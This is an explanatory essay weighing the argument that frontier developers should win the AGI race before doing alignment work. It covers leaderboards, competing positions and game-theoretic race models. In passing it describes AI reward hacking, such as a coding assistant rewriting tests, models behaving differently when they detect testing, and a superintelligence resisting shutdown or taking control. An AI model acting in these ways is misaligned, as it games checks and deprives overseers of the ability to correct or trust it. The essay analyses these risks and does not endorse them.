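# The race to AGI and the view that alignment can wait until it is won

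## The race to AGI, alignment research, and the view that alignment can wait

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it first. Several of them also fund research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of their leaders say they do both at once. Some technologists hold, or act as if they held, the win-first view, which is that winning the race should come before work on alignment.

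### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI uses the term to mean AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). An example would be one system that does a tax accountant's job and a contracts lawyer's job better than either of them. Some people think AGI is more or less here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival.

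Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, such as a system that designs a vaccine overnight by steps no immunologist can follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likes the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he explained in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* as ten million polymaths, all of Nobel Prize standard. That level of ability is probably between AGI and ASI.

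A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now also SpaceXAI). A firm that builds a hotel-booking assistant on top of one of their models is not one.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a large amount of data, mostly by predicting what comes next, such as the second half of a recipe given the first. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards some results over others, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. But the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded the boat in a simulated race for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go in circles, crashing into the same targets repeatedly. Alignment failures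 in products can look similar. A misaligned coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human work. For example, a model might help its developer design a successor in six months, and that successor might need only three months to help design the next. Amodei believes the beginnings of this process are already visible, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

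The alignment tax is the extra time or money needed to make a system aligned, or the resulting loss of performance. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Because some of the delay was for security, only part of it counts as an alignment tax. If a developer has a three-month lead over the next developer, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

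### Who is racing, and how close they are

Three American companies keep trading first place. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines the test results and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Google's best model had 50. A day later, Google took the lead when Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By the middle of November, Anthropic had retaken it with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored 61 and placed third behind Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis,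 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Which model leads often depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down a single index by subject and finds that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google held the top places in the last week of November on Arena, where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, and that Meta's Muse Wonder was tied on points for third.

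The best-placed Chinese model in that vote, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, but it was only 39 rating points behind first place. Under the standard Elo formula, that means voters prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Votes reflect taste more than ability, though, and the gap is wider on the Intelligence Index. About the index's new version, 60% rests on private tests or held-out answers. When Artificial Analysis moved to it, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, or in this case soon may be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. The top open-weight model was again one of Moonshot's. The older, more public tests may have made trailing models look closer to the leader than they were.

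Index points do not convert neatly into months, which are what matter in a race. In the passage about the delay, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That fits the best outside figure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI for an average Chinese lag of about seven months. It adds two months because Epoch counts from public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for a while first. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing or shrinking. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says China is steadily closing it. The jump from 3 points to 12 on the index suggests the opposite, but the yardstick changed, so the two figures may not be comparable.

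### Four positions that sound alike

People who argue about the race often misunderstand each other, because at least four different positions can lead a company to buy the same chips and publish similar blog posts.

The simplest argument for waiting is that alignment is not a special problem. On this view, an AI system that misbehaves is a faulty product, and its maker will fix it because customers won't tolerate the fault, just as carmakers fix faulty brakes. Researchers who doubt the larger risks, such as Yann LeCun, come close to this view. People who hold it aren't postponing alignment, because they think there is little to postpone.

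The win-first view grants that alignment is a serious problem but holds that work on it should come after the race, using the time a lead provides. A developer a year ahead could, if its rivals kept to their present speed, stop for eleven months to work on alignment and still be first. The nearest public statement of this idea comes from Amodei. In February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he proposed that the United States use export controls to hold a two-year lead over China and spend part of it on safeguards. But he was talking about a country's lead, and Anthropic was already doing alignment research rather than waiting for the lead to be won.

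Amodei says he holds a third view, that a careful company should stay at the frontier to make the frontier safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this "Race to the Top", as he calls it, should work. Anthropic publishes its safety methods and rivals adopt them. Recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. He insists that this does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also concedes that the method works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

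Some readers don't draw this distinction. Roger Dearnaley, a sympathetic commenter under StanislavKrym's post, describes Anthropic's aim as developing AI safely before someone else can do it unsafely, which is very close to what Amodei disowns. thezvi, an unsympathetic reader, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. The practical difference from the win-first view is timing, because a company that stays at the frontier for safety's sake has to do the alignment work as it goes and accept losing ground for it.

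Finally, some people think nobody should race at all. Some of them decline to take part. The researcher Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he sees as a race between it and OpenAI. Others want everyone to stop together, which faces different objections. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Thezvi points out that this is an argument against one side stopping alone, and wants to know whether Amodei would accept a pause that included all relevant parties.

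Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. It differs from abstaining because training continues. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar on 30 November 2026, calling for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people before better safeguards are in place. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant losing human control. Their proposal sets a condition on racing, but OpenAI has not withdrawn.

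### The win-first view as an argument

Few company leaders state the win-first view outright, so it helps to write down what somebody would have to believe in order to hold it:

1. Someone will build AGI or ASI anyway.
2. The first to arrive gains a lasting advantage.
3. The winner can do alignment later at no great loss.
4. The winner will then stop and do it.

American officials state the first two explicitly. Curi and colleagues quote the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

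The case for staying in the race depends heavily on the belief that someone will build AGI anyway, as a small calculation in Dearnaley's comment illustrates. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the careful developer builds AGI first and 60% if anyone else does. The careful developer then lowers that chance by 20 percentage points by dropping out, but only if someone else does build it. If dropping out made it more likely that nobody built AGI for another twenty years, 60% would be the wrong number to compare with.

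People who expect the advantage to last usually cite recursive self-improvement. If AI systems do most of the research, a developer that is three months ahead also has better researchers, so its lead may grow.

It is much harder to find anyone asserting the other two premises, that alignment can be done later at no great loss and that the winner will stop. The first could mean that today's alignment methods will still work on a far more capable system, or that the more capable system will do the alignment research itself. Both versions require that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but that is a promise to give up the race under a certain condition. The win-first view needs a developer that stops after it has won, with its rivals some months behind. Somebody who accepts only the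 claims about China and about winning has a reason to hurry, but those claims don't show that hurrying will end well.

### What alignment researchers do

Alignment researchers study whether a developer can specify what it wants precisely enough to train for it, and whether the trained system then adopts that goal or a related one that happened to earn the same rewards. They also ask how people can supervise work that is too long or too difficult for them to check, and whether a model that behaves well in tests behaves the same way when it has reason to think nobody is watching. These questions are unsettled, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

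Alignment research is mostly experimental. Some researchers change how a model is trained, using better rewards or written principles, and measure the effect. Others create situations designed to catch finished models misbehaving, or train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether colleagues can find it. Interpretability researchers search the numbers inside a model for patterns that accompany behaviour such as lying. Nearly all of this requires a capable model, and Amodei, in a passage The Indian Express quotes, calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Alignment research therefore happens alongside capability research, often in the same building and on the same models, whereas the win-first view puts it afterwards. The need for capable models gives that view some support, since later models will be better to study, but Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He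 wants an extra year or two to work with models like the present ones before more dangerous ones arrive.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model of the race can show what follows if developers have certain goals and knowledge. For instance, it may show that cutting safety is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing course alone, even though all of them would be better off if all were careful. The model can't show whether real companies have those goals. Experiments in which people play a development race get a little closer to answering that, because the players can act in ways the modeller didn't expect, but a student playing for pocket money is in a different position from a chief executive with investors. Experiments with language models raise the further concern that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the game.

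Experiments can show that a failure happens in existing AI models and whether a remedy removes it. Applying those results to a superintelligence requires extrapolation, sometimes a great deal of it. A test that finds no failure is also weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use.

Company documents are good evidence of what a company promised, and when. The most useful are the safety frameworks, in which developers publish which safeguards they need at which level of capability. Company documents are weaker evidence of what the company will do. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly whom Curi and colleagues quote, complains of a long history of technology firms "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Conduct is better evidence, because it requires the company to give something up, but it still needs interpreting. ABC News' *Anthropic delays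 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) relies on Amodei's account of Anthropic's six-week delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one batch of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily find out. Counts of safety staff and computing power also need interpreting, because they measure effort and somebody has to decide which work counts as safety.

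An incident shows that something can go wrong but not how often, because outsiders hear only of cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Insiders know more, but those who speak publicly are not a random sample, and their fears don't determine how they will act. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote in support of him that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the decade. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

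## The argument for winning first, tested premise by premise

### Someone will build it anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for hurrying in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. "China isn't at all out of the game yet," he wrote, and he thought the survival of the free world would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the passage as the essence of the view they oppose. Later in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. People who argue this way think that if a country holds back, someone else will just get AGI first.

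It is far from clear that China is racing, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, that researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and that many developers published their models' weights, which would be strange in a race for domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) came to much the same view, but two of its three authors also made the 2025 argument, so it isn't independent confirmation. It finds that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues worry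 that Americans will talk China into a race it had not planned to enter.

A defender of racing can answer that public behaviour is weak evidence about a secretive government, and that some Chinese firms are quite open about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Many others could also try to build it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and they concede that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. Even a treaty that everyone obeyed might therefore only delay superintelligence.

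The premise that someone else will build AGI anyway is much more plausible for a company than for a country. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would carry on from level with it or a few months behind. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would have less to follow, and following is easier than pushing the frontier forward, since a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs (a technique called distillation). It's plausible that someone will build AGI eventually, but the case for hurrying depends on someone else building it just as soon regardless, which seems doubtful.

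### The winner gains a lasting advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the prize a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things large enough for "complete world domination". In the usual account of how AGI would provide one, AGI could do most work and its owner could run a great many copies, so research and industry would speed up enormously. A country could then turn its far better economy and technology into a far better army. Aschenbrenner thought the resulting advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

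Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require an extremely rapid jump in military capability, because other countries could keep up with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. They think superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The United States does not dominate a country that can still destroy American cities in retaliation, however good American software is. Some analysts fear that AI could overcome deterrence, for instance by finding an enemy's submarines or creating a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them.

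In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander presents the need for speed as a dilemma. If AI is an ordinary transformative technology, like electricity or the car, it hardly matters who wins. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Even in military technology, being second usually means having something slightly worse. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were a bit less stealthy. Nuclear weapons were an exception because there was no slightly worse version of them.

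Alexander argues that AI would be like nuclear weapons only in a very fast takeoff, where AI reaches some threshold and starts improving itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes a lead of centuries overnight. Winning would then matter a great deal. But nobody could fix alignment afterwards, because the system would go from slightly better than a person to godlike just as quickly, leaving its developer no chance to find the faults at one level before it reached the next. Alexander complains that people inconsistently treat AI as just another technology when someone raises alignment and as the decisive weapon when someone proposes a delay.

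He allows one good reason to race. If somebody worked out how to align AI, he would want that person to reach the dangerous threshold before people who didn't care. But this reason depends on solving alignment first, which is the reverse of the win-first view.

The dilemma is weaker if takeoff happens at an intermediate speed. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think it likely that if developers keep scaling without an agreement to slow down, the world will see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lag of seven months, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for China, would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress. An army six years ahead has a real advantage, and a developer with months rather than hours between one level of AI and the next could do some alignment work. So there is a range of speeds at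 which winning matters and alignment isn't hopeless. Complete domination would still be hard to achieve. As Katzke and Futerman (2025) recall in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It gained great influence but did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about distance. People who favour racing seem to imagine some level of AI that gives its owner power over anyone one level below. It may instead take a gap of fifteen levels, say level 30 against level 15. Leads that large are difficult to build if each further gain costs more computing power and data than the last. They are also difficult to keep:

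- **Theft.** On a common five-point scale of security, people generally place AI companies at two or three. Only level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state, and the companies probably can't get to four or five with a few months of quick fixes. A rival that steals the weights has caught up, provided it knows how to use them.
- **Distillation.** A rival can also recover a good part of the lead this way, and needs only ordinary paid access to the model.
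- **Sabotage and attack.** A government that expects its enemy to dominate it has a strong reason to break the enemy's data centres, with software or with missiles.

None of this is conclusive, as the two authors admit. AI might make companies much better at defence. It might also find more efficient ways to train its successors, and if those gains don't run out quickly, they could put the leader far ahead. But an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly and recursively improves itself, is also when people are most likely to lose control of the systems, and if they do, no person or country has the advantage.

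People also disagree about how much it matters who wins. Alexander thinks there would be so much wealth after a technological singularity that almost any ruler who isn't a sadist would be acceptable. In his view, Xi Jinping would have no reason to put people in camps if nobody could revolt. This seems too relaxed, because it relies on the ruler being decent when nobody can remove him. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable, and add that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator.

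### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if someone else may build AGI and the winner may dominate, it doesn't follow that a self-interested country should race. They explain why with four versions of a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers are payoffs to one of the countries, and only their order matters.

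| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With the numbers in the top row, each side does better by racing, whether the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it's how supporters of racing usually see the situation.

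The paper then lowers the payoff when both countries race, because a race raises the risk of several catastrophes, including an AI takeover and a preventive war. This change alone leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. The paper also lowers the payoff of racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is true in the strict sense, since racing and holding back now do equally well against a country that holds back. But racing still does better against a country that races, so a nervous government would still race.

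The argument therefore depends mostly on the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper's justification is that cooperating countries could share safety techniques, agree on rules, check each other's compliance and lower the risk of war. The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both countries hold back because each expects the other to, and one where both race because each expects the other to race. If we take the numbers more literally than the paper intends, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. With the payoffs in the row above, holding back would only match racing if the country were certain that its rival would hold back.

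This is why they deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The correction is useful, but somebody who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate will not accept the 5. The paper doesn't estimate how likely that cooperation is. It points to Cold War agreements between the superpowers, and to the fact that frontier training still needs large computing clusters, which inspectors could monitor.

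Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. Scott Bessent holds roughly this belief when he says the Chinese won't pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that nobody is certain to race, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do so. They also mention in a footnote that extinction may be far worse than living under a rival. If it is, the payoff when both race could fall below the 0 for holding back alone, and racing would be a mistake even against a rival that races. Similarly, in the formal model of Roussel and colleagues, racing is most tempting when two countries are nearly level and least tempting when they consider losing control very harmful.

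Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, but by a different argument. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, as supporters of racing assume, but argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If China knows that an American project will end its independence, it has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It would refrain only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win. Losing control of a technology that can overpower a superpower's army would also be terrible. If the people in charge did keep control, they would have power over their own country as well as others, which could threaten the liberal democracy they meant to defend.

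Rendall and colleagues aren't sure the war would happen. They think politicians may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. That may be right, but it doesn't help the case for racing much, because a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to race for it either.

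The optimism about inspection in Katzke and Futerman's paper is more doubtful. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the wider economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But so far the most capable systems have come from companies that sell them to the public, and it's hard to see how an inspector would tell a data centre training an AI office assistant from one training something much more dangerous.

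### Alignment can come later

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Researchers who study weak models often can't tell whether their results will apply to strong ones, and the systems they want to learn to align, those that match or surpass people, don't exist yet. Stronger models may also do some of the research themselves. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align its successors. Google DeepMind, in its published approach, also expects AI to help people supervise AI. If alignment research can only advance as fast as the models do, slowing model development gains little.

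Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that stronger models are better to study, but reply that racing leaves less time to study each one. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is the best available for, say, six months instead of twelve, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before something more dangerous replaces it. They get less done at every level of capability, and therefore less in total by the time models reach the level that matters.

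The arithmetic assumes that researchers work at the same speed in both cases. If AI assistants sped up alignment research as much as they sped up everything else, six months of work could achieve as much as twelve. How much current models can help has to be tested, but there are reasons to doubt that they would close the gap. A developer in a close race has a strong incentive to use its AI assistants for capability research instead. Some alignment research also can't be sped up, because learning how a model behaves after a year of use takes a year. People also have to check the assistants' work, which gets harder as the assistants improve. In 2023 Aschenbrenner gave the example of a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for anyone to understand. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they have to trust the system that produced it, even though the research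 was meant to establish whether they can.

A deeper objection is that there may be only one chance to get alignment right. The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In ordinary engineering people learn from failures, so when a bridge falls down, later bridges are built better. But after the first misaligned system able to take control, nobody would be able to build a better one. Rendall and colleagues, unlike the book, don't treat disaster as a foregone conclusion. But they do think that a superintelligence would have strong reasons to prevent people from switching it off, and that the only chance to stop it would come before it was superintelligent. If that's right, a developer can't leave alignment until after winning, because winning means building the system that already had to be aligned.

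A developer might say that it will build the system in a closed laboratory and examine it carefully before releasing it. That is better than releasing it unexamined, but it works only if the laboratory contains the system and the system behaves there as it would outside. Frontier models can already often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. The one-chance argument is weaker if capability rises slowly, because early failures might be survivable and informative when each system is only a little stronger than one people already understand. But on Alexander's argument, being first also matters least when capability rises slowly.

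Even a developer that solved alignment would have solved only part of the problem. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war over it, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until nobody was really in charge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the remedies for these risks are mostly laws, treaties and habits, which take years to establish and which faster models do little to speed up.

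### Whether a developer can win without alignment

Some people think the win-first view gets the incentives wrong because competition itself rewards alignment. Aschenbrenner argued this a year before *Situational Awareness*, in *Want to win the AGI race?* (posted as leopold, 2023). He told people who wanted to beat China that they should put much more into alignment, since it might decide whether they can release their AGI at all. He didn't believe anyone would be allowed to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, any more than the drug regulator would approve a medicine with those odds. Nor did he think businesses would use a future GPT-7 throughout the economy if its maker couldn't stop it from breaking the law. Even if safety blocked release in only half of possible futures, he argued, solving alignment would be worth a lot of money.

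His argument depends on the public reacting strongly to AGI. He compared AGI with covid, which most of America ignored in February 2020 and locked down over a few weeks later. He expected a clumsy but intense response, and thought a developer whose best answer to "will it go haywire?" was "probably not" would not succeed.

That forecast hasn't held up very well so far, at least in Washington. Rendall and colleagues describe an administration that is determined to remove regulatory barriers and argues against regulation by citing the danger of losing ground to competitors. It is using the race to argue against the public response that was supposed to make racers careful.

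Customers are a more dependable source of pressure. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that chatbots make things up, and that businesses are slow to use an unreliable system for anything important. A company that solved this would gain a large advantage, so every company works on it. Safety and quality are hard to tell apart in this area, and Trout expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing common accidents.

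Buyers can notice when an assistant invents a refund policy, but they can't tell whether a model has a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. Most of the victims would have had no part in the sale. The threat of lawsuits doesn't solve this, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and Trout thinks many AI start-ups could plausibly be unable to cover a $20 billion liability. Companies that burn through money and depend on rapid growth feel the risk of falling behind more than the risk of catastrophe. Trout sums up the industry's approach to catastrophe as "we'll deal with it when we get there". This is close to the win-first view, but it is a critic's description, not something the companies have said.

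Trout also points to a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. When the question included common problems such as biased decisions among its examples, the total stayed about the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that the industry neglects catastrophic risks most, but a change in the wording of a question is weak evidence for that. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks and wants the government to require insurance against catastrophe, though the company didn't fund the research. Still, the distinction between common and rare accidents doesn't depend on the survey.

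Companies therefore have a commercial incentive to fix failures that happen often and that customers can see and trace to the product. They have little commercial incentive to fix a model that behaves well only when people are checking, since it sells just as well as an aligned one. The incentive is also weak for systems that a company doesn't sell. Aschenbrenner was writing about deployment, but a developer that uses its best model in-house to design the next one has no customers to satisfy, and recursive self-improvement would begin with this kind of in-house use.

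### The winner will stop

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States use its lead to improve safety. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote. He meant that the country could "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is probably the most careful version of the win-first view in print, because Aschenbrenner explains what the lead is for.

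Rendall and colleagues object that it isn't clear how this would work. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then persuade or force China to accept its terms. It would also have to care about safety at that point. They note that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

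Even a winner that does care would need some way to tell when to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares how capable a developer's systems are with how capable they could be while the developer can still handle them safely. The developer must hold back when its systems are about to pass that limit, which requires someone to know where the limit is. Experts disagree on whether anyone would detect a misaligned system before it had taken control, and there is no agreed test to settle the question.

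More likely, the developer would have some worrying results, some reassuring ones, and a staff divided over what they meant. In his 2023 post, Aschenbrenner predicted that safety would stay ambiguous until very late and that the ambiguity would prevent release. At a company with a competitor three months behind, it could easily encourage release instead. The developer also may not know that it has won. If a decisive advantage depends on being far enough ahead, there is no definite point at which the race is won, and one more month of progress will always look like a sensible precaution.

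The argument also depends on the size of the lead. In March 2023 Aschenbrenner thought China was a few years behind. Amodei recently estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months at most times. Neither figure is precise, but the United States now has much less time to use for alignment work. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so one that stopped for three months would probably lose first place to another American company before China became a factor. The United States could use its whole lead only if all its frontier developers stopped together, and that requires the kind of agreement that people who hold the win-first view tend to think impossible. The lead could also end in a day if someone stole a copy of the weights.

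Recursive self-improvement might widen today's leads, as a defender could argue, but a lead would grow this way only while the systems kept improving themselves. A winner who paused to work on alignment would stop that growth, and would give up the most by pausing when the lead was growing fastest.

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent, and it isn't an encouraging one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, a longer lead than Amodei thinks any American AI company has. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused, and the United States kept making bombs during the talks. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

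## Mathematical models of developers who trade safety for speed

A developer may neglect safety because a rival would otherwise build AGI first, even if it knows that this could cause a disaster that would hurt it as much as anyone. Since 2013, philosophers and economists have built several game-theoretic models of this situation to find out how much safety a rational developer gives up and what would make it give up less.

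### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the model that most later models build on or respond to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

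A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on the runner-up. Call the gap in capability between them Δ, and suppose the leader chooses precautions of s. The runner-up can make up the gap only by going slightly below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would be safe with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is its payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the runner-up gets 1 − e in that case, for an average of s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

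s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place. So it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader can take precautions of only 0.1 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, it can take precautions of 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up would then have to cut its own precautions to 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4, the same as it gets by staying behind (0.5 × 0.8). If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with precautions just under 0.5, and would prefer that payoff to the 0.48 it would get by staying behind.

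This result partly supports the win-first view. A lead increases safety, as Aschenbrenner said it would, and a large enough lead produces complete safety. But halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. The model also makes the outcome depend entirely on the winner's precautions at the moment it finishes, so somebody who thinks the winner could stop and add the missing safety afterwards will say that Armstrong and colleagues have assumed the answer.

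### Whether the least careful developer wins

The scoring rule favours whoever gave up the most safety. If two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the more capable team chooses precautions of 0.8 while the other chooses 0.6, their scores are −0.2 and −0.1. The less capable team wins because it took fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster is 40% instead of 20%. This effect grows with the number of teams. If three equally capable teams chose their precautions at random between 0 and 1, the average team would choose 0.5, but the average winner would have chosen 0.25. With ten teams, the average winner would have chosen about 0.09. Anyone who judged the danger by the average team's precautions would therefore greatly underestimate it.

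When the teams in the model choose rationally, competition makes them all less careful but doesn't favor the most reckless. If they know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams also choose more safety, because they can give up some speed and still compete, and the winner is the most careful team in the race.

The teams in the model differ only in capability, and all have the same enmity towards each other and the same, correct, view of the danger. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. If one thinks the risk of disaster is 1% and its equally capable rival thinks it is 30%, the first will probably cut more safety precautions and win. Selection then favours developers that underestimate the risk. This is a particular problem for the win-first view, because such a winner is also the least likely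 to stop and work on alignment after winning.

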